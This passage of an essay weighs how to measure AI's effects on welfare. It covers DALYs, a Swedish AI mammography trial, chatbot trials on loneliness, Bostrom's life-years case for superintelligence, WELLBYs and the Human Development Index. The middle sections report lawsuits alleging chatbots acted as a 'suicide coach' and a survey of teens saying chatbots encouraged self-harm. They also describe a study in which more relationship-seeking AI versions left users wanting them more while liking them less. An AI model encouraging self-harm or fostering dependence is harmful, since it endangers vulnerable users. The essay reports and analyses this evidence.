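Suppose an AI system for diagnosis prevents the deaths of 1,000 people aged 60 in one year, and each lives another 25 years, for a total of 25,000 years of life saved. That same year, an AI companion app leaves 500,000 people mildly depressed for twelve months. Salomon and colleagues' weight for mild depression is about 0.145, so the app causes a loss of 500,000 × 0.145 = 72,500 DALYs. A minister who counted only deaths would conclude that AI had done good that year, when counting DALYs would give a net loss of 47,500 healthy years.

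The result doesn't depend on the exact weight for depression. In the 2010 round of the study, mild depression had a weight of 0.159, with an uncertainty range from 0.107 to 0.223, according to the copy of the weights published by jefftk. That whole range is above 0.05, the weight at which the app's harm would equal the diagnostic system's benefit. But the 2010 weight for a mild anxiety disorder was 0.03. If doctors diagnosed the 500,000 people with mild anxiety instead of depression, the loss would shrink to 15,000 DALYs and AI would do more good than harm. The two conditions often occur together, so the result would depend heavily on which one doctors diagnosed.

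Each user of the app loses the equivalent of 53 healthy days, while each of the 60-year-olds would have lost 25 years. Someone who thinks that no number of 53-day losses can outweigh a thousand early deaths will object to adding them together, whatever the weights are. Deaths are also easier to count. Registrars record each one, but most people with mild depression never appear in any register, so researchers have to estimate their number from surveys. DALYs cover more of what AI might do to people than death counts do, but they are a less solid measure.

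### AI in breast cancer screening

There is some unusually good evidence that AI benefits health. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the readers spot cancers.

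Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both groups had 98.5% of healthy women correctly cleared. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. AI also reduced the reading workload, which matters in countries that don't have enough radiologists.

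The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a fall of 12%. That is about 11 fewer cancers among the roughly 53,000 women in each group, and the difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Gommers and colleagues had designed the trial to test whether AI was at most 20% worse than two radiologists, and the result met that standard.

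The trial did not compare deaths. Finding a cancer early often saves a life, but some of the extra cancers AI found might never have harmed the women who had them, and in those cases it led to diagnosis and treatment with no benefit. Showing an effect on deaths from breast cancer would take many more years and probably more women, and by then hospitals would long since have replaced the system. So even where AI is very likely doing good, and researchers have run a large randomised trial, we still don't know how many lives or healthy years it has saved.

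### Deaths linked to chatbots

The evidence of harm takes a much weaker form, lawsuits and personal accounts, though the harm may be serious. PolitiFact describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who say ChatGPT acted as their son's "suicide coach". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven other parties sued the company in November 2025 over deaths and mental health crises. In 2024 a mother sued the company behind Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, and the company denied her allegations. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) interviews the lawyer Meetali Jain, who has heard from hundreds of people who blame chatbots for suicides, delusions or dependency.

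In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) collected 71 news articles from September 2025 to January 2026 and found that they described only 36 separate cases. Suicide was the most common outcome, in 35 of the 61 reports with enough detail to classify. Over half of the reports relied on chat logs or screenshots, and only one cited police or medical documents. Journalists tend to write about the worst cases, and nobody knows how many users had similar conversations and came to no harm. Chung and colleagues conclude that such reports cannot establish what caused the deaths.

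*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reviews a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% of whom reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The figure is alarming, but it relies on the teenagers' own accounts of what the chatbot meant and doesn't show how many acted on the encouragement. The review also describes a long-running study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, so heavy users may be at greater risk partly because people in distress turn to chatbots.

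National statistics will not soon show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and die by suicide at the world average rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year. About 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if AI had no effect. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, 900 more people would die each year, but the increase would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in the figures. If chatbots instead saved 900 lives a year by persuading people to get help, that would be just as hard to detect.

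Individual records don't help much either. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents discovered the conversations five months after she died. Her death certificate would give the cause of death but not mention those conversations. Counting such deaths properly would require coroners to ask routinely about chatbot use, and companies to let researchers compare users who died with similar users who did not.

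### The hope of much longer lives

These effects are tiny compared with what some people expect. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten (quoted in manton's *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). He also thinks life expectancy could double to 150. His reasoning is that it almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75, so another doubling would be "on trend" (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*).

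The life table gives a reason to doubt that last step. Much of the 20th-century gain came from preventing childhood deaths, which a country can do only once. In the invented table, preventing every death before age 80 would raise life expectancy from 63.6 to 90. Getting to 150 would require medicine to slow or reverse ageing. AI may make that possible, but the earlier trend is little evidence for it.

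The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the possibility seriously and asks what risks would be worth running for it. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching such a system has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, then launching it raises life expectancy as long as

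(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same formula would give 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the threshold would be 67%. Bostrom considers the objection that people value the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth, and that few would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He applies a formula for diminishing value from health economics to the simple choice above, which lowers the threshold only from 97% to about 93%.

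Bostrom's paper is mainly about how long to wait before launching advanced AI. Delay gives researchers time to make the system safer, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. Under most of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best delay is a few years at most, and often the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding when to have a dangerous operation, which is a fair reply to anyone who treats the present as safe. Waiting is better for the young than for the old and the sick, who may not live to see the benefits.

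Häggström objected to the paper's leaning towards speed, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of what is troubling about this position comes from adding up years. Suppose superintelligence were certain to kill 96% of people and give the other 4% a life of 1,400 years. The average would be 56 years, more than the 40 people would have left without it, so going ahead gives the higher total, but hardly anyone would accept that choice.

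The calculation also counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom chose that restriction and left future generations for later work, and in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. But if it matters that people exist in the year 2500, extinction is a far greater loss than the 40 years each of us would miss.

A more practical problem with using expected life-years as an indicator is that nobody can observe x. Two people who agree about every death so far could put x at 1% and 90%, but they would both calculate the same number from a life table.

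### Disabled people and the weights

Suppose two people aged 40 need a treatment to stay alive, and the hospital has one dose. Either would live another 40 years with it. One has a disability that the QALY scale weights at 0.7, so treating her produces 28 QALYs, and treating the other patient produces 40. A hospital that maximised QALYs would let her die because she was disabled.

Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, accepts that treating the healthier patient does more good, but thinks it would be unfair because the other patient's life is already less good than it might be. He wants to leave the estimate of benefit unchanged and consider fairness separately. The same distinction helps to explain the reaction to killing 96% of people for the sake of the rest, since a risk that everyone shares is fairer than certain death for most.

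Many disabled people would deny that their lives are worth less at all, and some evidence supports them. In a 1998 study that Bostrom cites, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most, which implies a quality weight of at least 11/12, or about 0.92. The people appointed to make decisions for these patients underestimated their reluctance to give up time. If even people who know a patient well get this wrong, members of the public judging from a short description may too.

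Giving every year a weight of 1 would be wrong, though, because the measure would then show no benefit from an AI system that prevented a million cases of blindness. People who have adapted well to a disability can still reasonably want others to avoid it. The weights seem defensible for tracking a whole country from year to year, especially if statisticians publish deaths and unweighted years of life beside the total. Using the weights to instruct a hospital's AI system on who gets the dose is much harder to defend.

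### What the years are like

Broome suggests that the value of a life is the total of the person's wellbeing at each moment, and that QALYs and DALYs are specialised versions of this idea. He recommends it as a default but admits he knows few theoretical arguments for it. A life that improves might be better than one that gets worse, even if the totals are the same, or a life's ending might matter more than its middle. On another view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", years after about 70 add little. If that were true, there would be much less reason to hurry towards superintelligence. Bostrom rejects this view because he suspects that late years seem unappealing mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with them.

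Even if adding up wellbeing is correct, the weights in use cover only health. A man who loses his job to an AI system at 50 and then lives to 90, with a chatbot for company and nothing he needs to do, adds no DALYs unless he becomes ill. The woman in the residential home would also add none if she were well, whoever made her decisions. A country could therefore reach Amodei's 150 healthy years while most of its people had lost their work, their friends and their say in how they were governed. Bostrom's quality weight for life after superintelligence could in principle take account of these losses, but he has to assume a value for it because a medical examination would not provide one.

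## The case for asking people how their lives are going

A man who loses his job to an AI system at 50 and stays healthy adds nothing to his country's DALYs, but he could tell an interviewer that his life has got worse. Many governments already pay for surveys that ask people how their lives are going. The economists Richard Layard, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and Paul Frijters think the answers should be a central test of public policy, and Layard and De Neve make the case in *Wellbeing: Science and Policy* (2023).

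The argument assumes that people are the best judges of their own lives. The designer of an index of income, health and friendship has to decide how much income makes up for losing a friend. When people rate their own lives in a survey, they make that judgment themselves. One broad question can also cover effects that nobody thought to list. No statistician choosing indicators in 2015 would have included grief at losing an AI companion, but anyone who felt it could have given their life a lower rating.

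People may be better at reporting how they are than at explaining why. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Six in ten often or always scroll through online content when they are lonely, and those who do so find it about as helpful as others find seeing people in person. They may be right about how scrolling affects them over the next half hour but wrong about its effect over the next year. People's answers about their lives can be useful even if they don't know what AI has done to them, because researchers can work that out by comparing groups.

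### Satisfaction, feelings and purpose

Survey researchers ask about at least three different things, and AI could move them in different directions.

| Subject | Typical question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" | 0 to 10 |
| Daily feelings | "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" | 0 to 10 |
| Meaning or purpose | "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" | Yes or no |

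British official surveys use the questions about satisfaction and happiness, and the Gallup World Poll has used the one about purpose. The same person can answer these questions differently. A new parent might have had a miserable day yesterday but be fairly satisfied with life and feel more purpose than ever.

Surveys can also ask about a single feeling, such as loneliness. In a Gallup poll reported in Mahoning Matters' *Young American men are ‘uniquely’ lonely compared to other countries, poll finds*, 25% of American men aged 15 to 34 said they had felt lonely for a lot of the previous day, compared with 18% of all Americans. Feelings change faster than life satisfaction, so the Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* suggests that AI developers ask about feelings often and about life satisfaction occasionally.

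### Counting in WELLBYs

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. If an AI tutor raised life satisfaction by 0.1 points for 10 million people for a year, the gain would be 1 million WELLBYs. The UK Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The tutor would be worth about £13 billion a year, which a minister could compare with its cost.

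WELLBYs can also include deaths, but someone has to decide which life satisfaction rating is as bad as being dead. In the earlier example, an AI system saves 25,000 years of life and a companion app leaves 500,000 people mildly depressed for a year. If the people saved would rate their lives at 7, and 0 is as bad as death, the system produces 7 × 25,000 = 175,000 WELLBYs. The app cancels out that gain if it lowers its users' life satisfaction by an average of 0.35 points. If a rating of 2 is as bad as death, the system produces only 125,000 WELLBYs, and an average fall of 0.25 points cancels them out.

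The man who lost his job would count too. If losing it lowered his life satisfaction by 0.6 points for 40 years, he would lose 24 WELLBYs.

### Does more income make people more satisfied?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. One explanation is that people judge their income against their neighbours' incomes, which were rising too. If that is the full explanation, an AI boom that made everyone richer would leave them about as satisfied as before.

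The economist Betsey Stevenson disagrees in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI. Average life satisfaction in the Gallup World Poll correlates at about 0.8 across countries with the logarithm of GDP per person. A given percentage rise in income goes with a similar rise in satisfaction in each of the 25 largest countries. She and Justin Wolfers looked for an income above which satisfaction stops rising and did not find one. The relationship between satisfaction and the logarithm of income was, if anything, slightly stronger among richer countries.

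Easterlin and his colleagues have replied that happiness rises and falls with income over booms and recessions, but that the two don't move together over longer periods. Some evidence from the United States supports them. Stevenson herself shows that since the early 1990s the share of Americans who are "very happy" has fallen and the share who are "not too happy" has risen, while the economy grew. She thinks this may be partly because most of the gains went to people who were already rich. Americans also became more isolated, and the average time they spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020.

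The evidence seems good enough to reject the view that income doesn't matter. It is much weaker evidence that the next doubling of income will make people more satisfied, because rich countries also differ from poor ones in health, safety and government. Stevenson's claim is about what happens when income rises and everything else stays the same, but AI will probably change other things too.

If life satisfaction does follow the logarithm of income, distribution matters a great deal. In the earlier example, AI made one person in 100 a hundred times richer and did nothing for the rest, so average income rose by 99%. The average gain in log income was log(100)/100, or 0.046. If everyone's income had risen by 99% instead, the gain would have been log(1.99), or 0.69, and average life satisfaction would have risen about 15 times as much.

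### If AI brings income and removes work

People in poor countries, however, were more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives had purpose, according to the Gallup answers from 132 countries that Stevenson uses. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, who had studied the same pattern, found that the difference disappeared once they allowed for religion. A country's average income has little relationship with whether people said that they had done something interesting the day before, or felt proud of something they did.

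Since 2024, Japan's government has asked people to rate their *ikigai*, roughly what makes life worth living, on a scale from 0 to 10. Richer people report more of it, but income is linked much less strongly to ikigai than to life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in the community matter much more than income. Stevenson concludes that income alone does very little for meaning, not that income harms it.

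Suppose, using invented numbers, that doubling someone's income raises their life satisfaction by 0.2 points and that losing their job lowers it by 0.6, apart from the effect of the lost pay. If life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, making up for the lost job would take three doublings, or eight times their old income. Nothing in the evidence on meaning suggests that even this would restore their sense of purpose.

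Research on unemployment supports the pessimistic side. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) followed Germans through major life events. People's satisfaction mostly recovered within a few years of a divorce or the death of a spouse, but men who became and stayed unemployed remained dissatisfied. Still, these men were out of work in a society where most men their age had jobs. If hardly anyone had a job, being without one might carry less shame, and friends would be free on weekdays.

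Retirement may be a better comparison. Stevenson cites research finding that low-paid workers felt more purpose after they retired. Many jobs are dull, and people do them for the money. She expects the greatest loss of meaning among knowledge workers, whose work is a large part of their identity.

She also compares AI with the household appliances of the 20th century. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners at first led women to keep cleaner houses instead of giving them free time, and in 1965 American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week. Many felt that the work no longer had much point. Over the following decades women found other roles, and the share of women who were in the labour force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. However, much of their new purpose came from paid work, while people replaced by AI would have to find theirs in family, friendship, volunteering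 or politics, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

A government that expected AI to replace many workers would therefore want to ask people about their sense of purpose as well as their satisfaction, and to publish the answers separately for people with and without jobs. Otherwise, higher incomes could hide a loss of purpose.

### What happened when researchers assigned people to use chatbots

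Most direct evidence on AI and reported wellbeing concerns chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so a holiday or a change of season could have caused both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

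Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they saw less of other people. This held even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels on these measures. But the researchers did not randomise how long people chatted, so someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

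The factors that the researchers did randomise had small effects. With time spent chatting held constant, people who used voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed, and people given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. Even the comparison between voice and text is confounded, because being assigned voice also led people to chat for longer.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial with the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered an AI model's internal workings to make it act more or less eager to form a relationship with the user, and 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first people found the friendlier versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100, but the gap fell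 to four points by the twentieth conversation. The friendlier versions also improved people's mood about 2.5 points more right after a conversation, and this benefit shrank over the month too.

After four weeks, the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or on loneliness and social connection. But they made people sadder about conversations ending and more eager to seek AI companionship. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This is a mild version of what Parfit's imaginary drug does, and a reason to distrust measures that rely on what people choose.

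The trial also shows why it matters when people are asked. amandango's *AI Wellbeing Dashboard* proposes ranking AI products by how users say each conversation affected them. This would be cheap and fast, but Kirk and colleagues' evidence suggests that the friendlier versions would rank higher because they lifted users' mood, even though that lift shrank over the month and led to no detectable gain in wellbeing.

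A null result in a trial of this size does not rule out effects that would matter nationally. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. The standard deviation of life satisfaction is typically around two points, so an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would be 0.1 points, the same size as the imaginary AI tutor's effect. Across 10 million people, that would be a million WELLBYs gained or lost each year.

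Advice from AI seems to do little to help or harm wellbeing. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most about their health, careers or relationships and the rest about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. They were no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies. However, one conversation is a small intervention, and both British trials used models much less advanced than today's.

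### Chatbots compared with people, and with no AI

Whether a chatbot relieves loneliness depends on what it replaces. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial of 296 first-year students. For two weeks, each student texted another student every day, talked to a chatbot designed to be an ideal friend, or wrote a one-sentence diary. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot left students in a less negative mood than the diary but was no better at reducing loneliness, even though it expressed more empathy than the human partners. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people also need a chance to give support.

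Other trials have had results more favourable to chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises experiments in which an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger did. It notes that the students who texted each other had briefly met in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. Students on a campus have plenty of people to talk to, so the results might differ for a housebound 85-year-old.

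None of these trials measured what would happen if people stopped using AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned 306 people to give it up and compared them with 319 who were not asked to. Those who gave it up became less lonely and spent more time with other people, while their working time did not change. This is better evidence of harm than the MIT and OpenAI trial, because that trial had no such comparison group. But participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported the benefits they expected from a break.

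Going without generative AI seems to make people less lonely, yet the average American user would have to be paid about $124.50 to give it up for a month, according to the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Both findings could be right. Someone may value AI highly for their work even though it takes up evenings they would have spent with friends, or people may misjudge what giving it up would be like. Adding the $124.50 to a measure of welfare without asking about loneliness would leave out that harm.

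### People who choose to use chatbots

Surveys cover far more people than trials, but they can't separate the effects of chatbots from the reasons people turn to them. In the Gallup survey, 33% of young people had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier. The Gallup researchers, quoted by Gault, say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. Family life might explain both, since *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that wellbeing was more strongly linked to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits.

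Following the same people over time helps somewhat. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had kept up intensive use had slightly lower wellbeing, and the difference mostly disappeared once the researchers controlled for time spent with other people in person. This fits the idea that chatbots crowd out friends. But the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so people might have lost friends for other reasons and then turned to chatbots. More than 60% of the original users had also dropped out.

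National trends are also a poor guide. YouGov found that loneliness in Australia fell from 39% to 29% between September 2025 and May 2026, while Australians were using chatbots in more personal ways. Someone who looked only at those two trends might conclude that chatbots reduce loneliness, but the deactivation experiment suggests nearly the opposite.

The trials deserve more weight than the surveys. Together they make it fairly likely that companion chatbots briefly lift people's mood but are a poor substitute for human company, at least for people who can get it. They provide very little evidence about AI's effect on overall life satisfaction, which would also depend on jobs, income and health.

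### Whether a 7 stays a 7

Someone who has recovered from a disaster may rate their life the same as they did before it. If they really do feel as good as they used to, a hedonist will think the rating is correct. But they may have got used to less and stopped hoping for more. This problem, known as adaptive preferences, is one of the main arguments for measuring what people are able to do. Adaptation can also hide benefits. If AI cured a woman's blindness and her life satisfaction was back at its old level three years later, a survey then would show no benefit from the cure.

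People may also change how they use the scale. Suppose average life satisfaction is 7.0 in both 2026 and 2036, but when researchers in 2036 ask people to rate their 2026 lives by their current standards, the average is 6.2. Life may have improved by 0.8 points while people came to expect more from a life rated 7, or people may have forgotten how good 2026 was. Another check is to have people in both years rate the same description of an imaginary person's life. If the later group rates it lower, standards have probably risen, and researchers can adjust for that. Both checks are cheap, and governments would need to start them before AI changes people's expectations much further.

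The scale also stops at 10, so someone who answers 10 today cannot report an improvement. In countries where the average is already above 7, it can rise by less than three points however good life becomes. If 0 is as bad as death, a fivefold gain like the one Trammell and Jones estimate could show up in yearly ratings only if people had started at 2 or below. The ceiling matters little for the next few years, when most plausible changes are a fraction of a point, but researchers would need a new question if AI produced lives far better than any that people can now imagine.

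### Whether the answers can be averaged

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, raise the more basic objection that answers to these questions rank people but do not measure the distance between one answer and the next. Suppose everyone in a country answers 7 before AI arrives, and afterwards half answer 9 and half answer 4. The average falls to 6.5. But if the step from 7 to 9 is worth four units of wellbeing instead of two, each 9 counts as 11 and the average rises to 7.5. The survey answers are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether average wellbeing rose or fell.

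Bond and Lang show that this problem is very general. Suppose wellbeing in two groups, A and B, follows bell curves with averages μ and standard deviations σ. Suppose also that each step up the scale is worth more than the one before it, so that a rating of h is really worth exp(c × h) for some positive number c. The true average of a group is then

exp(cμ + ½c²σ²)

which rises with the spread as well as the average. If A has the higher average rating but B is more spread out, B comes out ahead whenever

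c > 2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²)

Unless happiness is spread out exactly equally in two groups, some stretching or squeezing of the scale will reverse which group has the higher average. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research this way, including research on Easterlin's paradox. Averages are hard to use for judging AI's effects because AI may well make lives more unequal, which would change the spread.

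The formula also shows how much the scale must be stretched to reverse the ranking. Suppose the averages are 7.0 and 6.8 and the standard deviations are 1.5 and 2. Then c has to be above 0.23, which makes the step from 9 to 10 worth about eight times the step from 0 to 1. That seems unlikely but not absurd. If the averages instead differ by a whole point, c has to be above 1.14, and the top step has to be worth nearly 30,000 times the bottom one, which hardly anyone would believe.

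Evidence also suggests that people treat the steps on the scale as roughly equal. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, found that the lower people rate their satisfaction with a job, a marriage or a home, the more likely they are to leave it later, and that this relationship is roughly a straight line. If the top steps were worth far more than the bottom ones, one might expect the line to curve. The evidence is indirect, since the decision to leave a marriage depends on more than how bad it is, but it makes it harder to argue that some steps are far larger than others.

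So a fall of a whole point in average life satisfaction would be strong evidence that lives had got worse, while a fall of 0.1 along with growing inequality would be open to dispute. In doubtful cases, governments can report how many people give each answer. The Office for National Statistics already publishes the percentage of people with low life satisfaction, which was lower in September 2026 than five years earlier, during the pandemic. That percentage doesn't depend on the size of the steps between answers. In the invented country, it would show that half the population had dropped from 7 to 4, however the other half's gains were valued.

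## The case for measuring what people are able to do and be

The people who dropped from 7 to 4 might answer 7 again ten years later, either because their lives had recovered or because they had stopped expecting anything better. Amartya Sen, who proposed judging economies by their death rates, also developed the capability approach, which is meant to measure welfare without depending on what people expect. It judges welfare by what people are really able to do and be, whether or not they choose it.

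### Fasting and starving

Sen separates what people have, what they achieve with it, and what they could achieve. Two students may have the same AI tutor, but one has a quiet room and speaks a language the tutor handles well, while the other has neither advantage. They will probably learn very different amounts, but someone who counted only tutors would conclude that they were equally well off.

Sen distinguishes achievements from options, and his best-known example compares a person who is fasting for religious reasons with one who is starving because she has no food. The two might weigh the same, but the first could eat and the second could not, so Sen considers the first better off. AI could create many such pairs. One man spends his evenings with a chatbot although he has friends who would be glad to see him, and another does so because he has nobody to call. One woman stops working because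 she has enough money, and another lives on the same income in benefits because no employer will hire her. Statistics on income, health and use of time could be identical within each pair.

A hedonist may object that an option nobody uses does no good, except perhaps by making people feel secure. One reply is that options work like insurance. If the chatbot company goes bankrupt, the man with three friends can still call them. Hedonists can accept that reply because it concerns how he will feel later. Sen's other reason for valuing options is that choosing is part of what makes some activities worthwhile, as with a fast, which is a religious act only because the person could have eaten. Hedonists are less likely to accept this reason.

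### People who expect little

Supporters of the approach distrust surveys mainly because of adaptive preferences. People who have been poor, ill or powerless for a long time may want only what seems possible, and so report contentment even though they have very few options.

In *Health: perception versus observation* (2002), Sen compared two Indian states. People in Kerala lived much longer than people in Bihar but reported far more illness. Sen attributed the higher reporting to Kerala's better schooling and medical care, which made people more aware of what doctors could treat. A government that relied on the survey answers would have sent its doctors to Kerala, although Bihar needed them more.

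Adaptation is far from complete, though. People in poor countries rate their lives much lower than people in rich ones, and the German men who stayed unemployed remained dissatisfied for years. Surveys are most likely to miss a loss that comes slowly and affects everyone, because nobody has a luckier neighbour to compare themselves with. For example, a child born in 2040 who never meets a human teacher or doctor may not feel the loss.

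But people who change their desires aren't always making a mistake. A surgeon who retires and stops wanting to operate has not lost anything she should regret. To distinguish her from someone who has given up hope, we need some view of which options matter.

### Nussbaum's list

In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, which includes planning one's own life; affiliation with other people; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She thinks a government should secure a minimum level of each for every citizen, and that providing more of one doesn't justify falling short on another.

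Control over one's environment is both political and material. Political control is being able to take part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. Material control includes being able to hold property and seek work on an equal basis with others. The woman in the residential home has less material control if someone else controls her money, however comfortable she is. Citizens could vote and still lack political control if ministers approved whatever AI systems recommended and elections changed nothing. A measure built on Nussbaum's full list should therefore fall when people lose power, but the best-known statistics that draw on the capability approach cover only a few of her items.

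### The Human Development Index

The most widely used of these statistics is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes for nearly every country. It combines health, schooling and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set a minimum and a maximum for each indicator and use Benin as an example.

| Indicator | Benin, 2023 | Minimum | Maximum | Score from 0 to 1 |
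|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 60.8 years | 20 | 85 | 0.628 |
| Schooling that children can expect | 10.4 years | 0 | 18 | 0.578 |
| Schooling that adults have had | 3.2 years | 0 | 15 | 0.213 |
| National income per person | $3,806 | $100 | $75,000 | 0.550 |

The health score is the distance from the minimum divided by the whole range, or (60.8 − 20)/(85 − 20) = 0.628. The education score is the average of the two schooling scores, 0.396. The income score uses logarithms, because an extra dollar does less to expand what a rich person can do:

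(ln 3,806 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) = 0.550

The HDI is the geometric mean of the three:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3) = (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

The Human Development Index (HDI) uses a geometric mean, so a very low score in one area pulls down the whole index. If AI doubled Benin's income and changed nothing else, its HDI would rise to about 0.546.

In a rich country, the same boom might not raise the HDI, because income above $75,000 per person doesn't count. Nine countries were already over that limit in 2023. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) gives Brunei's income per person as $75,827 and its HDI as 0.837. If Brunei's income doubled, its HDI would still be 0.837. The HDI also caps life expectancy at 85 years, so it would leave out most of the gain if Dario Amodei's prediction of 150-year lives came true. Iceland leads the 2026 ranking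 with 0.975, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia holds 37th place in UN human development ranking* (2026). Since no country can score above 1, Iceland's HDI can rise by at most 0.025.

UNDP can raise the limits, and may have changed one recently. Estonia's figures in the 2026 edition give a score of about 0.901 under the 2025 limits, but its published score is 0.904. Raising a limit makes room for future gains but lowers the scores of countries where people's lives have not changed, so UNDP would also have to recalculate earlier years.

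Changes in the HDI are also weak evidence of AI's effects. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) puts the rise in the global HDI at 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. That was the slowest progress since the index began, apart from the pandemic years, and it came while AI use was spreading fast. AI might have done very little for health, schooling and income so far, or it might have prevented the index from falling.

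The index also measures schooling by years spent in school, not by what students learn. A country where students let AI do their assignments for 15 years would get the same schooling score as one where students spent those years learning to write.

### Who shares in the gains

UNDP's inequality-adjusted HDI lowers each of the three scores according to how unequally people share in it. For Nepal, the adjustment cuts the index from 0.622 to 0.437. Adjusting this way seems a sensible way to detect a boom that benefits only a few people, but it can give badly misleading results.

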